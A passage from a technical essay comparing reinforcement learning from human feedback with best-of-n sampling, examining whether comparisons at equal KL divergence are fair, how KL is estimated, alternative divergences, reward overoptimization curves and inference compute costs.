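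*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, in an experiment that bears on whether it helps to sample from a policy that training has already changed. For each prompt, a learned reward model ranked 25 samples, and the policy then learned from the best and worst of them with the DPO loss. The samples came either from the starting policy or from one that DPO had already trained on human comparisons. At 1.4 billion parameters, sampling from the already trained policy gave a higher win rate against human-written summaries (59.3% against 56.1%), though that run also had twice as many training steps in total. At 2.8 billion, it gave a slightly lower one (59.4% against 60.8%). On this task, the starting policy's samples were about as useful as the trained policy's, but the experiment compared only final win rates, so it doesn't show whether this holds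 at higher KL.

### Where the explanation fits

This explanation accounts well for the high-KL end of Gao and colleagues' curves. A policy with a KL above 11 nats has, by definition, an average log density ratio above 11 nats, which is about the most that best-of-60,000 can give any single response. If some of the responses beyond that limit are good, only training can reach them with a practical number of samples, and reinforcement learning's higher gold peak suggests that some are.

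This explanation is much weaker at small KL, where the gap already appears. At 2 nats, at most about 8% of a policy's responses can come from a set with base probability e⁻³⁰. To explain the gap, this small minority would have to bring no more gold reward at that stage than best-of-n finds with a fraction of the KL. Results on the artificial task suggest that new solutions come only after long training. Chen and colleagues and *Ring-Zero* found earlier gains, but none of these groups measured KL, so nobody knows at what KL those gains appeared.

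Researchers could test this by training with reinforcement learning until its average gold reward matches that of, say, best-of-16, then recording each response's log density ratio and gold reward. If the excess KL comes from responses that sampling cannot reach, a small share of responses should have very large ratios and unusually high gold rewards. If it comes from off-target drift, the excess should appear across nearly all responses, including mediocre ones.

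Another test is to apply best-of-n to the half-trained policy. If early training makes later gains possible, the best of n samples from that policy should beat the best of n from the base policy, even where the two policies' single answers differ little. The evidence leans against this. In WebGPT, applying best-of-n to the reinforcement learning model gave no significant benefit over best-of-n alone, although that model had trained with a KL penalty. When answers can be checked, comparing pass@k is the same as comparing best-of-n with a perfect selector, and in Yue et al. the base models scored higher than the trained models at large k.

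## Whether comparisons at equal KL are fair

Every explanation of why reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same gold reward assumes that the two methods' KL figures are comparable. Researchers calculate best-of-n's KL from n, but they estimate a trained policy's KL from samples. Even if both figures were exact, they might not be comparable, because a nat of KL can have different effects under each method.

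### The KL of best-of-n

The usual formula for best-of-n's KL greatly overestimates it when the base policy has few different answers available. Beirami and colleagues derived the exact KL for models that choose uniformly among L possible answers. The exact KL follows the formula while n is much smaller than L, then levels off around n = L because further draws mostly repeat earlier answers.

The same effect appears in Google's Gemma 9B on some real prompts. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula is already loose at n = 20. These prompts were hand-picked to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

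The improved estimate needs only ε, the base probability of the winning response. When n·ε is far below 1, the estimate is almost the same as the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. When n·ε is well above 1, it is close to log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives the winning response. If the winner of best-of-64 has a base probability of 20%, the estimate is 1.61 nats and the formula gives 3.17.

Using the true KL would therefore widen the gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Suppose one prompt in five has only two equally likely answers, so that best-of-n's KL on it can't exceed 0.69 nats. The average KL of best-of-60,000 then falls from 10.0 nats to 8.1. A trained policy with 30 nats at the same gold reward would have 3.7 times as much KL as best-of-n, up from 3.0 times.

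### Estimating the KL of a trained policy

Researchers usually estimate a trained policy's KL divergence by averaging the log density ratio over a sample of its responses. This estimate is unbiased, with sampling noise as its only error, because they can compute the exact probability of any text under both the policy and the initial model.

In the simple case where training only shifts the averages of normally distributed attributes, the log density ratio at a KL of k nats has a standard deviation of √(2k) across responses, so a KL estimate from N responses has a standard error of √(2k/N). With 500 responses, the standard error is 0.2 nats at a KL of 10, or 2% of the value, and 0.02 nats at a KL of 0.1, or 20%. At a KL of 0.1, about 41% of individual responses have a negative log ratio, so a small batch can easily give a negative estimate, which is why Coste and colleagues averaged squared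 log ratios instead.

Rare, very unusual responses cause a larger error. Suppose one response in a thousand is a 1,000-token ramble with a log density ratio of 2 nats per token. These rambles add 2 nats to the true KL. A sample of 500 responses contains none of them 61% of the time, and the estimate is then 2 nats too low. If the sample contains one, it adds 4 nats to the estimate. So the estimate is right on average, but a typical measurement would understate reinforcement learning's KL.

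Gui and colleagues, whose estimates missed large changes in length, are more pessimistic about estimating KL because the problem is so high-dimensional. High dimension alone shouldn't be the obstacle, though, since each response contributes only one number to the average. Their other worry seems stronger, which is that a KL penalty trains the policy against the estimate itself, so the optimizer can exploit the estimate's errors. Best-of-n avoids this because it doesn't optimize against its KL. Most of the runs that Gao and colleagues compared with best-of-n had no KL penalty, so this problem can't have affected those runs.

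### Per token, per response and per prompt

A KL figure also depends on what researchers divide by. For example, suppose two trained policies, A and B, each answer one prompt in 20 tokens and another in 1,000.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| KL on the 20-token answer (nats) | 4 | 1 |
| KL on the 1,000-token answer (nats) | 10 | 20 |
| Average KL per response | 7 | 10.5 |
| Total KL divided by total tokens | 0.014 | 0.021 |
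| Average of the two answers' KL per token | 0.105 | 0.035 |

Policy A has a lower average KL from the base policy per response than policy B, but the average of its per-token rates is three times policy B's. The two per-token figures for policy A differ by a factor of nearly eight on the same prompts.

KL per response is the right measure for comparing optimizers, because the reward model scores whole responses and the reward–KL frontier uses the density ratio of the whole response. KL per token can also fall just because answers get longer. If a policy's answers grow from 100 to 200 tokens at a constant 10 nats, its KL per token drops from 0.10 to 0.05 nats without the policy getting closer to the base policy. Reward models often overvalue length, so per-token reporting can make a policy look closer to the base policy as it overoptimizes.

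Average KL can also hide large differences between prompts. Best-of-64 has at most 3.17 nats on every prompt, but a trained policy with an average of 3.17 could have 30 nats on one prompt in ten and 0.19 on the others. Researchers usually measure KL on prompts like those used in training, so the average misses any changes from training that spread to other kinds of prompts. A developer can avoid such changes with best-of-n by turning it off for those prompts, which makes its KL there exactly zero.

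### KL as an amount of optimization

Gao and colleagues (2022) conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much optimization different methods have done. They do not object to using it within one method, where it gave clean trends.

Besides the off-target changes described in the first explanation, another reason to distrust KL comparisons across methods is that some well-aimed changes alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. For example, a policy could match the base policy on 999 of 1,000 prompts and, on the last one, always write answers from a set with base probability e⁻³⁰. Its KL averaged over the prompts would be 0.03 nats, but anyone who used the last prompt would get answers the base policy almost never writes.

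The best argument for comparing policies at equal KL is that, unless the rewards are heavy-tailed, KL limits how much any method can raise the average reward. A low KL therefore rules out a large gain, though a high KL doesn't imply one. Two policies with equal KL have the same limit, so comparing them shows which came closer to it.

Some researchers, including Gui and colleagues and Amini and colleagues, rank methods by their reward–KL curves and treat KL as a quantity to keep low. This doesn't conflict with Gao and colleagues' advice, because the ranking doesn't require equal KL to mean equal optimization. It does require a reason to want less KL.

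### KL as closeness to the base model

The usual reason for keeping KL small is that it preserves what the base model could already do. Beirami and colleagues argue this and suggest that a compliance team could use a KL guarantee to show that a deployed policy stays close to one already judged safe.

The data processing inequality supports comparing methods at equal KL. It implies that the KL between two policies is at least as large as the KL between their probabilities of any yes-or-no property, such as giving a harmful answer. Unlike a benchmark, a limit on KL therefore limits how much any behaviour can change, including behaviours that nobody thought to test.

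The limit is loose at the KL values that matter here. Take a behaviour that the base policy shows once in 1,000 responses:

| KL of the new policy (nats) | Highest possible rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 3.17 (the KL of best-of-64) | 56% |

If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of the base model's samples, best-of-64 can raise its rate to at most 6.2%, because it can only choose among its 64 draws. A trained policy with the same KL could raise it to 56%. Best-of-n therefore protects against rare behaviours much better than its KL suggests, and a comparison at equal KL does not account for this.

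The best evidence for KL as a common scale comes from a 2025 comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by Shenfeld and colleagues. Losses on unrelated benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against KL on the new task, whichever method had produced the model. A quadratic fit explained 71% of the variance for the language models and 96% in a toy experiment with handwritten digits, where measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. They also fine-tuned a model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it had the same trade-off between new and old skills. The final policy therefore seems to matter more than the method that produced it.

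The evidence from *Retaining by Doing* is weaker. It reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and lost performance, so a straight-line fit to KL explains about 27% of the variance in lost performance. In the paper's simulation with normal distributions, supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the starting policy has a single peak. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting when there were several peaks, which is probably closer to a real language model.

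Shenfeld and colleagues' main figures also measure KL in the opposite direction from the one used to compare RL with best-of-n. In their toy experiment, KL in the direction used for that comparison was a slightly worse predictor, explaining 93% of the variance.

Neither study included best-of-n, and their results shouldn't carry over to it. KL on a new task predicts losses on other tasks because they all share one set of weights. Best-of-n doesn't change the weights, so it can't make the model forget anything. It can hurt performance only on prompts where a developer applies it, and only if the reward model prefers worse answers there. If the goal is to keep the model's other abilities, treating 5 nats of best-of-n as equal to 5 nats of reinforcement learning favors reinforcement learning.

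### KL as a predictor of overoptimization

For a given method and reward model, KL predicts overoptimization well. In Gao and colleagues' runs, changing the KL penalty did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends this to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also described these methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the win rate at each KL but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. So the curve has a similar shape across training methods, but the win rate at a given KL depends on the objective.

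Even the shape of the gold reward curve differs between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. With the illustrative constants used earlier, gold reward at 10 nats is 0.93 for best-of-n and 0.88 for reinforcement learning. The scores are similar, but best-of-n peaked at 6.25 nats and is getting worse, while reinforcement learning will keep improving until about 55 nats. A rule to stop at 10 nats would stop best-of-n too late and reinforcement learning much too early.

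### Four policies with the same KL

Other measures can rank policies quite differently. The table below assumes that the base policy's rewards follow a standard normal distribution and compares four policies with a KL of 1.84 nats, the KL of best-of-16. "Rewind-and-repeat", which Beirami and colleagues also analyse, keeps drawing responses until one scores above a fixed threshold. The last is a trained policy whose update is 60 degrees away from the most efficient direction, so it gains half the reward possible for its KL.

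| Policy | Mean reward | Win rate | Chi-squared divergence | Largest possible density ratio | Samples per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 94.1% | 7.3 | 16 | 16 |
| Rewind-and-repeat | 1.52 | 92.0% | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 on average |
| Exponential tilting | 1.92 | 91.2% | 38 | no limit | 1, if training reached it exactly |
| Trained policy at 60 degrees | 0.96 | 75% | 38 | no limit | 1 |

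Exponential tilting has the highest mean reward, best-of-16 has the highest win rate, and rewind-and-repeat has the lowest chi-squared divergence.

Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as an alternative scale to KL because both methods optimize it, and their gold rewards look much more alike when plotted against it. Using proxy reward also avoids the need to estimate KL. But it doesn't show how far the policy has moved, so a comparison on this scale would leave out the whole difference in KL that needs explaining. Proxy reward also depends on the reward model, which makes it hard to compare experiments that used different ones.

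Win rate suits a reward model trained only on comparisons, but it saturates near 100%. Best-of-64 beats the base policy in 98.5% of comparisons and best-of-1,000 in 99.9%, so the extra 2.7 nats of KL raise the win rate by less than two percentage points. Win rate also ignores how much better the winning response is.

**Chi-squared divergence.** This is the average density ratio over the optimized policy's responses, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so chi-squared penalizes very large ratios far more. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that uses it. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards. Then

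true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · chi-squared)) / r

With r = 0.9, best-of-16 is guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.66 standard deviations. Exponential tilting at the same KL has no such guarantee, because its lower bound is negative. These are worst-case bounds. If the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, tilting raises the true reward by 1.72 standard deviations, compared with 1.59 for best-of-16.

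Chi-squared divergence is also very hard to estimate. If one response in a thousand has a density ratio of e²⁰, it adds 0.02 nats to the KL and about 485,000 to the chi-squared, and most samples of a few hundred responses would not include such a response. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test on language models, the median true reward rose from a base of 16.37 to 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with a KL penalty. That 0.13 difference is smaller than the spread between random seeds for the KL penalty, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

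Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by the states they visit as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward favoured cheaper treatment. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the KL between the policies' action distributions gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy's −72.6 thousand. Penalizing the KL between their distributions of visited states and actions gave −48.9 thousand, against −43.4 thousand for training on the true reward.

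Averaging the action penalty over steps can make a large total divergence look small, as per-token reporting does. A penalty of 0.02 nats per step becomes 10 nats over 500 steps. An alternative is to measure the divergence between the states the two policies visit. For a chatbot answering a single prompt, the action and state divergences are equivalent, so this alternative would not change the comparison in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations. Measuring the state divergence requires training a second network to tell the two policies' states apart, and the measurement's accuracy depends on that network.

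Comparing each method at its peak gold reward requires no common scale. Gao and colleagues found a higher peak for reinforcement learning. But finding the peak requires gold scores, which developers don't have during ordinary training, and a policy trained past its peak may be much worse. The two methods also need very different amounts of computation to reach their peaks. With the illustrative constants, best-of-n needs about 1,400 samples per answer.

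### Inference cost

Gui and colleagues call the comparison between best-of-n and trained models "not fully fair" because best-of-n uses extra compute for every answer. Generating the samples in parallel can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the compute.

Training takes more compute than best-of-n at the start. If one answer takes one GPU-second, the extra samples for best-of-64 use up the 320 GPU-days that Stiennon and colleagues spent on training after about 440,000 answers, and those for best-of-16 after about 1.8 million. A busy service would soon produce that many answers, but a research team scoring a few thousand would not. Counting the compute needed to score the samples would favour training slightly more.

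The ranking of sampling methods also changes when they are compared at equal compute instead of equal KL. At a KL of 1.84 nats, best-of-16 has a higher win rate than rewind-and-repeat. If both draw 16 samples on average, rewind-and-repeat has the higher win rate, 96.9% against 94.1%, but its KL rises to 2.77 nats. Beirami and colleagues leave open how to design a method that does well on compute, reward and KL together.

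Some methods reduce the compute that selection requires. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing among candidates after each block of tokens, instead of only at the end, generally gives similar trade-offs between reward and KL with about a tenth of the samples. Another method is to train a model to copy best-of-n. In Amini and colleagues' tests, this took about as long as ordinary PPO once they had estimated how the base policy's responses rank. With 32 samples per prompt, the estimates took 10 minutes on one A100 GPU, and the trained model was competitive with models trained on more samples. It still fell short of best-of-n at equal KL, so part of best-of-n's KL savings depends on its extra compute.

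### Where equal KL is the right comparison

Comparing the methods at equal KL is fair for questions about efficiency. With the same base policy, prompts and proxy reward, it shows which method gains more reward for the same divergence from the base policy. Excess KL is defined in these terms, so the gap doesn't depend on how well KL serves other purposes. The known measurement errors understate the gap, since correcting the best-of-n formula widens it and missing rare responses makes reinforcement learning's KL look too small.

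Equal KL also works for comparing different settings of one method, such as two sizes of reward model under PPO, and for a developer who must keep KL below a limit set in advance. If that limit is meant to prevent rare bad behaviour, a limit on the density ratio would do so more directly.

Comparing the two methods at equal KL is misleading about which policy is more overoptimized, because they peak at different KL. It is also misleading about lost abilities, since best-of-n changes no weights, and about which method to deploy, since best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to match the KL of a policy at 10 nats. For models that act over many steps, a small KL per step can still lead to very different outcomes, so researchers would need to compare the states that the policies reach.
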